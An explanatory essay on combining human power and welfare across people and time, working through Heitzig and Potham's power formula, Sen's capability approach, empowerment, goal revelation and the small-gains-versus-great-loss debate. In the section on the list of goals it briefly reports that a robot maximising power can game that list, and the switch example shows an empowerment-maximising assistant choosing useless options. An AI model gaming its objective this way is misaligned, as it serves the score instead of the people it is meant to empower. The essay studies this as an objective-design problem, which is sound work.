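# Adding up human power and welfare across people and across time: totals, fairness to future generations and lock-in

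## What is being added up, and over whom and when?

Aggregation, in ethics and welfare economics, means combining how well off many people are, at many times and in many possible outcomes, into one number or ranking. Economists aggregate when they compare climate policies whose effects last for centuries, and health planners do it when they value longer lives. Most of this work concerns welfare, which is how well a person's life, or a moment of it, goes for that person. A smaller and newer literature concerns power, a person's ability to achieve any of a wide range of goals they might have. Anyone who aggregates either one must decide how much the worst-off count, whether people who live later count for less, and how to judge a future that has a large total but can't be undone.

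Suppose a valley has one river and two residents, Ada and Ben. The council can sell the river to Ada, who will dam it and irrigate her land at once, or keep it in common. There are two periods, now and later, and the later one is equally likely to be wet or dry. The table gives each person's power in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty among k outcomes has log2(k) bits, so 6 bits is a sure choice among 64 outcomes, 1 bit is a sure choice between two, and 0 bits is no choice.

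| Person and period | Sale, wet | Sale, dry | Commons, wet | Commons, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, now | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben, now | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ada, later | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben, later | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

The sale creates more power now, 7 bits against 4, and gives most of it to Ada. The commons leaves more for later, 4 bits against 3 when averaged over the weather. Over both periods, the expected total is 10 bits under the sale and 8 under the commons. Dividing by the four combinations of person and period gives averages of 2.5 and 2. The smallest entry is 0 under the sale (Ben, in a dry later period) and 1 under the commons. A council that goes by the total or the average therefore sells the river, while one that goes by the minimum keeps it. The total and the average agree here only because both futures contain the same two people. They can rank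 options differently when the number of people changes, which population ethics studies.

Both kinds of rule have well-known faults. The economist Amartya Sen objected in *Equality of What?* (1979) that under a sum of welfare, the tiniest gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality. A rule that puts the worst-off person first ignores how much better-off people lose. It ranks a pair of welfare levels (3, 2) above both (10, 1) and (4, 1), although the better-off person gives up seven units in the first case and only one in the second. It also lets the interests of one worst-off person override those of a billion others.

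### Welfare, resources, capability and power

The table could have held resources such as income, land or water instead of bits of power, but people differ in what they can do with the same resources. *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a standard example, the bicycle. How much mobility a bicycle gives its owner depends on her body, whether she has learned to ride, whether local custom lets women cycle, and the state of the roads. Capability, in Sen's sense, is what a person is really able to do and be, given all these conditions. A citizen who has a legal right to vote but no car, and whose polling station is 200 kilometres away, has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability.

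Sen arrived at this idea by applying the rival measures to one case. A disabled man gets half as much welfare from any given income as his neighbour does. A planner who maximises the sum of welfare gives him less income than the neighbour, because the same money produces more welfare when the neighbour has it. John Rawls's theory of justice measures advantage by "primary goods" such as liberties, opportunities and income, and on that measure the disability entitles the man to neither more nor less. A planner who equalises total welfare helps him only while he is unhappy. If his welfare matches his neighbour's because he has a cheerful temperament or has learned to expect little, he gets no extra help, though he still cannot get about.

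Power, in this literature, is closely related to capability. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026), inspired by Sen, developed a formula for long-term human power that an AI system could have as its objective. They differ from the capability tradition on which abilities count. Sen includes only those that people have reason to value, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a list of ten. Heitzig and Potham count the ability to bring about any state of the world that a person might want. This avoids the need for a list of worthwhile abilities, but it also means counting the choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid, a stock example of a trivial capability.

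### The case for counting power, and the case against

The main reason for preferring power to welfare is that we don't know people's goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025) argued in an earlier version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, that people's preferences change, that observers cannot identify them, and that predictions of them will always be uncertain. Their measure therefore covers the goals a person might have, without assuming which one they do have. It still needs a model of how people would act if they had a given goal. The argument seems strongest for people who are not yet born, since nobody can ask them what they want.

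Avoiding paternalism is another reason to look at opportunities instead of achievements, and it is the one Sen and Nussbaum give most often. Widening people's options lets them decide what makes a life good, whereas a planner who promotes particular achievements has to decide for them. Looking at options also reveals losses that contentment hides, as with Sen's cheerful disabled man. A technical advantage is that everybody's chance of attaining a goal lies between 0 and 1, which rules out the "utility monster", an imaginary being whose boundless capacity for welfare lets it dominate any sum.

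Power's advantage over welfare in ease of measurement is smaller than is sometimes thought. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that people's choice sets may be observable, whereas their individual utilities generally are not. But what people have achieved is almost always easier to observe than what they could have achieved, so anyone who measures power must rely on a model of choices that people never made.

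The first objection concerns options that go unused. If Ada only ever wants to grow barley, and could grow it under either plan, it is hard to see what good the other 63 outcomes do her. Sen partly answers this by pointing out that fasting differs from starving because the person who fasts could have eaten, so an option can matter even to someone who declines it. This is convincing for food but much less convincing for a choice between washing liquids. It also doesn't help with infants or people with advanced dementia. We owe them nourishment and health whether or not they can choose these things, and a measure of choice may record very little of what good care does for them.

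The total also depends on how one divides up the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham concede that some goals come in many more variants than others, which can distort the result. Counting can also overstate what people can do together, because several people may each have an option that they cannot all use. For example, two parents of an infant may each be able to take a demanding job only if the other does not, but a naive count includes two jobs for the household. Heitzig and Potham reduce this problem by scoring each goal at the probability of attaining it, averaged over what other people might be trying to do.

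A measure of power that is neutral about goals has to include the abilities to kill and to pollute. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise, but have not proved, that a system maximising their formula would seldom give anyone the means to hurt others, because harming people usually reduces their power and the formula gives extra weight to those who have least. Even if this is right, it covers only harms that reduce the victim's options. Cruelty that causes pain without limiting what the victim can do would not change the score. Adding up welfare has a similar problem. Rawls pointed out, in a passage that Sen quotes, that anyone who adds up satisfactions must include the pleasure some people take in others' lack of liberty.

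Power seems reasonable to secure for competent people whose goals we do not know, but a poor substitute for welfare when the problem is suffering or an inability to choose. More total power in the future would not necessarily mean better lives.

### Conditions on a ranking

Welfare economists usually choose among rules like the total or the minimum by writing down conditions that a good ranking should meet, called axioms, and working out which rules satisfy them. The valley can illustrate the axioms that matter most here.

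Anonymity requires that the ranking stay the same when people merely swap places. If Ada and Ben swap rows in the table, so that Ben buys the river, the sale is exactly as good or bad as before.

Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, an outcome improves when some of the quantity moves from a better-off person to a worse-off person without reversing their order. In the first period of the sale, moving 2 bits from Ada to Ben changes their amounts from 6 and 1 to 4 and 3. The total is still 7, so a council that looks only at the total sees no improvement and violates the principle.

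Separability requires that people whom a choice does not affect have no influence on the ranking. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) formulates this as the condition that adding the same group of people to two populations never changes which of the two is better. The minimum rule fails this requirement. If a hermit up the valley has 0 bits whatever the council does, the minimum is 0 under both plans, so the minimum rule ranks them equally, although it favoured the commons before the hermit was included. The total satisfies separability. Later derivations rely heavily on this condition. Heitzig and Potham prove that separability, anonymity and a few milder conditions together require the power of a population to be calculated by applying a fixed function to each person's figure, adding up the results, and converting the sum into a final score. *Ranking Multidimensional Alternatives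 and Uncertain Prospects* (2015) derives similarly precise formulas for whole tables that are separable by rows and by columns at once.

A discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight is multiplied with each further period. If the later period in the valley repeats indefinitely and all periods have equal weight, the commons overtakes the sale at the fourth repetition, 20 bits to 19. With γ = 0.5, the commons never overtakes the sale, and the discounted totals approach 10 bits for the sale and 8 for the commons. Discounting conflicts with anonymity if anonymity covers generations as well as contemporaries, because swapping an early generation with a late one then changes the result. Heitzig and Potham adopt anonymity among people alive at the same time. Across time, they adopt an axiom of impatience, which makes earlier power count for more.

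Lock-in is a state of the world in which some feature, such as who rules or which values prevail, will very probably persist for a very long time. It is not a condition on rankings. If the deed of sale binds every later council, Ada's family has locked in its control of the river. In a table with only two periods, that deed looks the same as a lease that runs out at the end of the second, which is one reason the length of the future being compared matters so much.

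### From one goal to an uncertain future

Heitzig and Potham build their measure in five stages. They start with how likely a person is to attain one goal, giving less credit the longer it takes. They combine this across all the goals the person might have to get that person's power at a given moment. They then combine the power of everyone alive at that moment, giving most weight to the least powerful, and next combine the moments of a whole history. Because the future is uncertain, the last stage combines the possible histories into one value.

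The order of these stages can change which future ranks higher. Suppose that in one future Ada has 4 bits now and none later, while Ben has none now and 4 later. In a second future, each of them has 1 bit in both periods. Taking the worst-off person's bits in each period and then adding the periods ranks the second future higher, by 2 to 0. Adding up each person's bits over their life first, and then taking the worst-off person's total, ranks the first future higher, by 4 to 2.

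Heitzig and Potham combine across people first and then across times, for reasons they call pragmatic. That order gives a figure for humanity's power at each moment, which is useful for comparing generations and for computing what an AI system should do. Growth and climate economics usually use the same order. Philosophers more often take whole lives first, and John Broome argues for this in *The value of living longer*. He imagines two histories in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all equally well off, except that in one history each person lives twice as long and there are half as many people. The two histories match at every moment, so anyone who values moments separately must call them equally good. Broome thinks this is plainly wrong, because long lives are better than short ones. A "complete utilitarian", who simply adds all welfare across people and times, accepts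 the conclusion because she thinks it doesn't matter how welfare is divided into lives.

The objection has less force against a measure of power than against a plain sum of welfare, because someone who will die soon can attain fewer distant goals, so each snapshot already includes part of the value of a long life. Broome considers a similar move for health, counting a person's life expectancy as part of her health at every moment, and doubts that anyone could justify it. Yet starting with whole lives also has a problem if one builds each life's value out of its moments. Cullity's review of Broome's book *Weighing Lives*, which shares the book's title, gives the example of Nelson Mandela, whose years on Robben Island were bad at the time, although his life as a whole went better for him because he triumphed over them.

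## How can one person's power be turned into a number?

Welfare economists have tried to measure one part of power, freedom of choice, by ranking menus, which are sets of options from which a person will get one. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, argued that economists who judge policies by people's quality of life need to take this freedom into account, because it is central to a good life. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that the only way to rank menus that meets three plausible conditions is to count the options.

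Under their conditions, any two menus with one option each give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice. A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, never changes which gives more freedom.

A farmer's choice of crops shows how the rule of counting options follows. Barley alone gives as much freedom as oats alone, so after adding wheat to both, {barley, wheat} gives as much freedom as {oats, wheat}. Wheat alone also gives as much freedom as rye alone, so after adding oats to both, {oats, wheat} gives as much as {oats, rye}. Hence {barley, wheat} gives as much freedom as {oats, rye}, although the two menus have no crop in common. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same size give equal freedom. A larger menu gives more freedom than a smaller one because it contains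 a menu of the smaller one's size and at least one more crop.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the conditions to find which one forces the result. If an extra option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, the theorem also allows a ranking on which all menus are equally free. If removing a shared option may also change the ranking, the theorem allows rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest as well. The result therefore depends mostly on the condition about single options, which is the one that rules out considering what the options are like.

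Sen objected to counting options because their quality and diversity matter as well as their number. By a simple count, a farmer who must choose among three failing crops has as many options as one who can choose among three thriving ones. Choosing among three colours of sack for the same barley also counts for as much as choosing between growing barley, keeping sheep and leaving the valley.

One way to account for the quality of options is to value a menu by its best option. But then a graduate who would become an engineer in any case gains nothing from being free to teach. Another way, which Foster also examines, allows for several preferences that the graduate might turn out to have. One menu gives at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. Variety then matters because different preferences favor different options, but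 many pairs of menus remain unranked. The economist Kenneth Arrow made all menus comparable by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option across preferences. Foster notes that if every possible preference is equally likely, as one might assume when nothing is known about what a person wants, Arrow's method can reduce to counting options again.

### Empowerment

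Counting options assumes that people get what they choose. Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, also covers actions with uncertain results. It treats a person's actions as a message and the later state of the world as what the receiver gets.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely results have 2 bits of uncertainty, and a result that is certain has none. The information that a person's actions carry about the later state is the uncertainty about that state minus the uncertainty left once the action is known. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take across all the probabilities the person could give to their possible actions. Engineers call this maximum channel capacity.

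Suppose Ada has two buttons, and each always lights its own lamp. If she presses each button half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp will light, and none once we know the button, so her empowerment is 1 bit. Now suppose there are four lamps, and each button lights one of its own two lamps with equal probability. There are 2 bits of uncertainty at first and 1 bit once we know the button, so her empowerment is again 1 bit. But she now gets the lamp she wants only half the time. Empowerment doesn't reflect this difference because its definition doesn't include goals.

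### From goals to bits

Heitzig and Potham define power in terms of goals. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Ada has harvested barley. Her capability for a goal, C, is 1 if she has already attained it and 0 if the world has ended without her attaining it. Otherwise, C is the average value it will have one step later, multiplied by a factor γ_h that is less than 1. This factor reflects that goals can become irrelevant over time. It is separate from the discount factor that sets how much later periods count in the total.

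For example, suppose that barley succeeds in half of all seasons, that Ada has two seasons to try, and that γ_h is 0.9. If the first season fails, C at the start of the second is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. C at the start of the first is then 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45), or about 0.65. This is lower than her 0.75 chance of getting a harvest at all, because γ_h discounts a harvest for each season it takes.

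The axioms behind C don't fully determine this formula. They require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what will happen, and to follow consistently from the capabilities one step later. Capability must also be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and 1 only once the person has attained it. Curved versions of the formula meet these conditions too, and Heitzig and Potham describe their choice of the simplest one as pragmatic.

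They then combine the capabilities for all the goals a person might have into individual power:

I = log2 Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over a list of possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. With ζ = 2, one squares each capability, adds the squares and takes the logarithm of the total.

The axioms determine more of this formula. Four of them together force a sum, in which one applies the same function to each capability, adds up the results and converts the total:

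- All goals on the list count alike.
- More capability for any goal means more power.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

A preference for reliability then makes the function curve upwards, because power must rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. For example, when chances of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.2 and 0.8, with ζ = 2, the sum of the squared chances rises from 0.52 to 0.68. This reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle. Heitzig and Potham favour inequality in how attainable one person's goals are, though they oppose inequality among people.

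The exponent comes from requiring that the ranking of two situations stay the same when delay shrinks every capability by the same factor. Given the earlier axioms, only a function of the form C^ζ, up to a constant multiple, meets this requirement. The logarithm comes from requiring that independent choices add up. If Ada can choose among 4 crops and separately among 8 buyers, she has 32 combinations, and the logarithm turns 4 × 8 into 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

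### The value of ζ

The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1, but its exact value matters whenever results are uncertain. The table gives Ada's scores in bits for five sets of buttons. Each lamp is a possible goal, and the scores don't account for delay.

| What the buttons do | Empowerment | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 1.5 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons each light their own lamp | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
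| Two buttons each light their own lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two buttons each toss a coin between two lamps of their own | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same lamp lights whatever she presses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of four lamps lights at random whatever she presses | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

With ζ = 2, the two coin tosses give 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 mainly for its symmetry, since full control over four lamps gives 2 bits and complete chance gives −2, as if nature held all the power that Ada lacks. Setting ζ to 2 also makes the link to empowerment mathematically simple.

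These reasons are about elegance, and the table gives a reason for doubt. At ζ = 2, Ada gets 0 bits with the coin tosses, although her choice of button can raise the chance that any given lamp lights from zero to a half. She also gets 0 bits when the same lamp always lights and she has no influence. The measure evidently gives higher scores for predictability as well as for influence.

Negative scores arise here because the list of goals leaves out the present state. Heitzig and Potham make the same simplification when they compare their measure with empowerment. Their full definition requires every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps power at 0 bits or above.

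### People who make mistakes

C depends on how a person would really act, so it falls if they make mistakes. Suppose Ada is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. She gets what she wants 90% of the time from a menu of 2, 56% of the time from a menu of 8, and 12.5% of the time from a menu of 64. With ζ = 2, these menus give her 0.70, 1.34 and 0 bits respectively, and a menu of 8 is the best size.

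Heitzig and Potham prove that, in general, the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want (e^β is 9 in the example). A system that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible.

This result depends on the preference for reliability, because with ζ = 1 a longer menu would always score higher. It also depends on a crude model of error, in which every added option is another chance to make a mistake. A shop that sorts its goods into departments can add options with much less confusion for its customers.

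Asking people to confirm an order involves a similar trade-off. Suppose Ada wants one of two things and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The machine starts again if she doesn't confirm, and γ_h is 0.99. Her capability for either goal is 0.891 if the machine obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The second confirmation lowers her capability because the extra delay outweighs the benefit of avoiding more mistakes.

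### Attaining a goal and revealing it

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, worked out how this kind of power relates to empowerment. Between the two they placed goal revelation, which is how much an observer of events could learn about which goal a person is pursuing. If N goals are equally likely beforehand, goal revelation is at most log2 N bits. They proved that

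floor set by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

The floor is a minimum for goal revelation, and it rises with individual power. If Ada usually attains whatever she pursues, an observer can guess her goal from what she attained. The more power she has, the fewer of these guesses can be wrong, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate into a minimum amount of information. This step assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals at once. The middle inequality holds because Ada's goal affects events only through her actions. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways she could act, including the way she does act.

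None of the inequalities holds in reverse. In one example, a person has three moves and wants to enter one of four rooms. A board nearby has seven switches that do nothing useful. If an assistant makes the switches work and blocks the doors, the person has eight distinguishable options at each move (flipping any switch, or waiting), so empowerment is 3 × log2 8 = 9 bits. Goal revelation and the capability for every goal are both 0. If the assistant instead makes the doors work and freezes the switches, empowerment falls to 3.7 bits, but goal revelation is 2 bits and the person can enter any room for certain. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the useless switches, and the gap grows without limit as switches or moves are added.

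The other example has two goals and a control panel that delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. Swapping the wires makes it deliver the wrong one 90% of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits either way, because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted. The capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0. This drop assumes that the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button, so the example is most worrying where people can't learn how a system works.

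Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 58% of environments, and the state with the most goal revelation also had the highest floor in 42%. A random pick among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the measures agree fairly well, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor ranked on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

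Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The conditions were also favourable, since every outcome was a goal and nobody had swapped the wires. The simulations used ζ = 1, which leaves out the preference for reliability.

The same paper suggests monitoring a system in use by measuring how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals each session satisfies on average. With four goals, a success rate of 90% and an average of one goal per session, goal revelation must be at least 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. Someone still has to record what people were trying to do. Goal revelation would also be above zero for a system that always delivered the wrong thing, so it means little without the success rate.

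### The list of goals

All the scores so far depend on which goals are on the list. Suppose one plan lets Ada choose among four crops and another lets her choose among three schools. If each crop and each school counts as one goal, the first plan scores 2 bits and the second 1.58. But if we replace each school on the list with its four courses, which she can also choose freely, the second plan offers twelve goals and scores 3.58 bits, so it now ranks above the first although nothing in the valley has changed.

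Dividing goals can also lower a score. With ζ = 2, a trip to market that is certain to succeed adds 1 to the sum. If the list separates a trip in rain from a trip in sunshine, and each is equally likely, the two goals add only 1/4 each, or 1/2 in total. So dividing goals by details that a person controls raises their score, while dividing them by details that the person doesn't control lowers it. Dividing some goals more finely than others can distort comparisons, but dividing every goal in the same way doesn't, because all scores then shift by the same number of bits.

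A list with even divisions can work well in a small world. In a simulation by Heitzig and Potham, a robot had no information about which cell of a small grid a person wanted to reach, and it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door blocking the person's way and then move aside. Outside a grid, it's much less obvious what the equal-sized cells would be.

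Heitzig and Potham suggest fixing uneven lists of goals by treating every single state in the model of the world as a goal. This simplifies the calculation and removes the need for a separate list, but it moves the arbitrary choice from the list of goals to the list of states. They had rejected the idea in their 2025 version because single states seemed too specific for complex environments and because the resulting list would behave badly when someone refined the model.

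Single-state goals would also bring back the problem with the switches. Three moves can produce 64 different patterns on the useless board, which are worth 6 bits if every pattern is a goal. The working doors lead to four rooms, and with the starting position that makes five states, or 2.3 bits, so the board would again score higher. To avoid this, someone has to decide that switch patterns are not goals, which is a judgement about what people might care about.

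Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising power can game the choice of goals on its list. Any list will also omit goals that nobody has thought of yet, which matters more the further ahead we look.

Even on a well-chosen list of goals, trivial goals count as much as important ones. Heitzig and Potham reply that one could weight each goal by the probability that the person has it, and update these probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose Ada can attain two goals, and there is a 90% chance that she wants the first and a 10% chance that she wants the second. Losing the second would then reduce her power by 0.15 bits instead of 1.

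The weights deal with the problem of many trivial options, but they have to come from beliefs about people's goals, which the measure was meant to do without. They also bring back the problem of the man who has learned to expect little. If he no longer seems to want to move around, his immobility hardly lowers his score. Heitzig and Potham present the weights as a way to move gradually from a system that only empowers people to one that helps them get what they want, and the faster the system learns their goals, the more it resembles an assistant.

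### Comparing two people's bits

A single capability means the same for everyone, but sums are harder to compare between people because the formula allows each person a separate list of goals. If Ada's list has 64 goals and Ben's has 8, and both can attain everything on their lists, Ada has 6 bits and Ben has 3. It would be strange to conclude that Ben needs help. Expressing each score as a share of the maximum gives both 100%, but then crossing off the goals a person can't attain could raise their score.

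The obvious answer is to use the same list of goals for everyone, which would fit Heitzig and Potham's hope of deriving the goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. But a common list can still be unfair. If it includes forty kinds of office job but only one kind of herding, it counts a clerk's freedom to change jobs but not a herder's freedom to move between pastures.

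The discount factor γ_h can also differ from person to person. A goal that someone is sure to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81 if γ_h is 0.9, and 0.25 if it is 0.5. With ζ = 2, these two factors would give two people with identical prospects, all two steps away, power values 3.4 bits apart. Using the same factor for everyone removes this gap but leaves out real differences in how long people can wait.

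We can choose between two plans for one person as long as we use the same list and factor for both. But to apply a rule that gives priority to the least powerful, we first have to compare different people's power to find out who has the least.

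## How should power be added across people alive at the same time?

Even if Ada and Ben share one list of goals and one discount factor, so that a bit means the same for both, the council still needs a rule for combining their figures. The simplest rule adds up the bits, regardless of who has them. At the other extreme, a rule can give strict priority to whoever has least. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defended such a rule in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He held that, once everyone's basic rights are secure, institutions should give the person with the fewest opportunities as many as possible, then do the same for the person with the next fewest, and so on. Economists call this rule leximin, and Van Parijs used it to argue for an unconditional basic income at the highest level a society can sustain.

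Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that lies between the two extremes:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone alive at a given moment, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a number above 0 that sets how much extra weight the least powerful get. When ξ = 1, someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes with certainty adds 1/k to the sum, so a person with no choice adds 1, a person with two options adds 1/2, and a person with a thousand options adds 1/1000. The smaller the sum, the higher P is.

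The table shows three ways of splitting four bits between Ada and Ben. When Ada has 3 bits and Ben has 1, for example, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, so P is 0.68.

| Ada's and Ben's bits | Total options | Total bits | P with ξ = 1 | P/ξ with ξ = 3 | Fewest bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 and 0 | 17 | 4 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 |

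The total number of bits is the same for every split, but P is highest when the split is even. If we added up options instead of bits, the total would be highest when Ada gets everything. As ξ grows, P/ξ approaches the power of the person who has least, so a very large ξ amounts to giving that person strict priority.

Heitzig and Potham also describe what ξ = 1 means in terms of options, for people who have many of them. If Ada loses one of 100 options, the council can make up for it by giving two more to someone who also has 100, or five more to someone who has 200.

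Favouring equal power can mean favouring unequal shares of a resource. Suppose the council has ten sacks of cement to give to two people, and building a well needs all ten sacks and gives its owner 3 bits of power. If five sacks are useless, an equal split leaves both people with 0 bits and a P of −1, while giving all ten sacks to one person raises P to −0.17.

### Where the formula comes from

Separability and anonymity already require a sum of some function of each person's power. Heitzig and Potham find the shape of that function with a condition about delay. A delay that multiplies everyone's capabilities by the same factor subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, because I is a logarithm. With ζ = 2, for example, a factor of 0.9 costs each person 0.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham require that such a loss never change which of two situations ranks higher. Only three kinds of sum meet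 this condition:

- the sum of 2^(ξI), which for ξ = 1 is the total number of options
- the sum of I, which is the total number of bits
- the sum of −2^(−ξI), which leads to P

The Pigou–Dalton principle then leaves only the last, because moving a bit from a more powerful person to a less powerful one doesn't change the total number of bits and never raises the total number of options. Heitzig and Potham show that the same result would follow from a different condition, that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Totals that can grow without limit violate this condition.

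Another of their conditions seems to make both of these unnecessary. It requires that adding an all-powerful person to a population leave P unchanged, because the measure is meant to prevent disempowerment. This already rules out totalling either bits or options, since such a person would outweigh everyone else in either total. So someone who accepts separability and the condition about delay, but doesn't share the formula's aversion to inequality, must reject this condition too.

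The logarithm in front of the sum is there so that one person's independent choices add up in P as they do in I. This no longer holds with several people.

### Does the formula protect a person's last choice?

In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it discourages an AI system from taking away anyone's last either-or choice. If Ben falls from 1 bit of power to 0, his entry in the sum rises from 1/2 to 1. If Ada also has 1 bit, her entry is 1/2, so no gain in her power, however large, can lower the sum by more than 1/2 or make up for Ben's loss.

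This argument compares Ben with only one other person. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that the protection holds against k other people who start with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, it holds against only one. If two others each rise from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 bits, P goes up even though Ben has lost his last choice.

In larger groups, tiny gains per person are enough. This follows from Heitzig and Potham's formula, though they don't work it out themselves. With ξ = 1, a thousand others have to lower the sum by just over 1/2 in total, or about 0.0005 each, which happens if each rises from 1 bit to about 1.0015. The table gives the figures for other values of ξ.

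| ξ | Number of others against whom the protection holds | Power to which 1,000 others must rise to outweigh the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0015 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0022 bits |
| 5 | 31 | 1.0091 bits |
| 10 | 1,023 | no amount is enough |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | no amount is enough |

With ξ = 1, the thousand people gain about 1.4 bits in total and Ben loses 1 bit. The formula is therefore close to a plain sum of bits when many people with little power each gain a little.

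Ben is safer if the others already have a lot of power. If they start with 10 bits each, none of them can lower the sum by more than 1/1,024, so it takes more than 512 of them to outweigh his loss.

The formula also gives no extra protection to a person's last bit of power. Subtracting the same number of bits from everyone never changes the ranking, so someone who falls from 64 options to 32 while others have 64 is protected only as much as someone who falls from two options to one while others have two. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, citing the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. This defence doesn't fit the formula very well, because a minimal right normally secures some fixed minimum and doesn't lapse when enough other people would gain a little from ignoring it.

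ξ must be about 33 to protect one person's last bit against eight billion others with 1 bit each. At that value, the formula comes very close to strict priority. Suppose one person has 1 bit and eight billion others have 2 bits each. P then rises if the first person gains 0.001 bits and each of the others loses 0.001 bits, a total loss of eight million bits.

### Many small gains against one great loss

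Philosophers disagree about whether enough small gains can ever outweigh one great loss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, while waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for another hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones immediately, however many millions are watching.

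Norcross (1997) argued in *Comparing Harms* that enough mild headaches are worse than one death. Many people disagree, but they would probably accept that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and that enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. Similar comparisons can be made for increasingly serious injuries, until some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

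Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to break the chain or give up transitivity. Breaking the chain means accepting that some harm is worse than any number of slightly smaller harms. Norcross finds this hard to believe even of death, since it would make one death worse than the severe mutilation of everyone else in the universe. Giving up transitivity can leave us with no best option. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people headaches, depending on which track the driver chooses. If each result is better than one of the other two and worse than the other, every track the driver could choose is worse than some other track.

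*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) reaches the same conclusion from small risks. It argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average, and that running this risk is better than all five million having a headache for a day. So one death is better than five million headaches. The first step is probably easier to reject, because each of the five million could reasonably accept the risk to avoid their own headache, whereas the person who is certain to die gets nothing in return.

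Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defended a compromise in which enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can. A claim counts only if its owner, caring about themselves as much as morality permits, could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Paraplegia counts against death because people may use their own resources to avoid it even if a stranger then dies, but a headache doesn't count against death because they may not let a stranger die to avoid one. We then choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

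Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, in which 64% gave his pair of answers. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, and about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death. He notes that the sample was not representative and probably included too many people interested in the question.

On Voorhoeve's view, Ben should keep his last choice however many others could gain 0.0015 bits, because nobody could reasonably put so small a gain ahead of a stranger's only choice. But no formula that gives each future a single score can follow his principle in general. Under the principle, a headache counts when weighed against a sprained ankle but not when weighed against a death. Its pairwise rankings can therefore be intransitive, whereas single scores always produce a transitive ranking.

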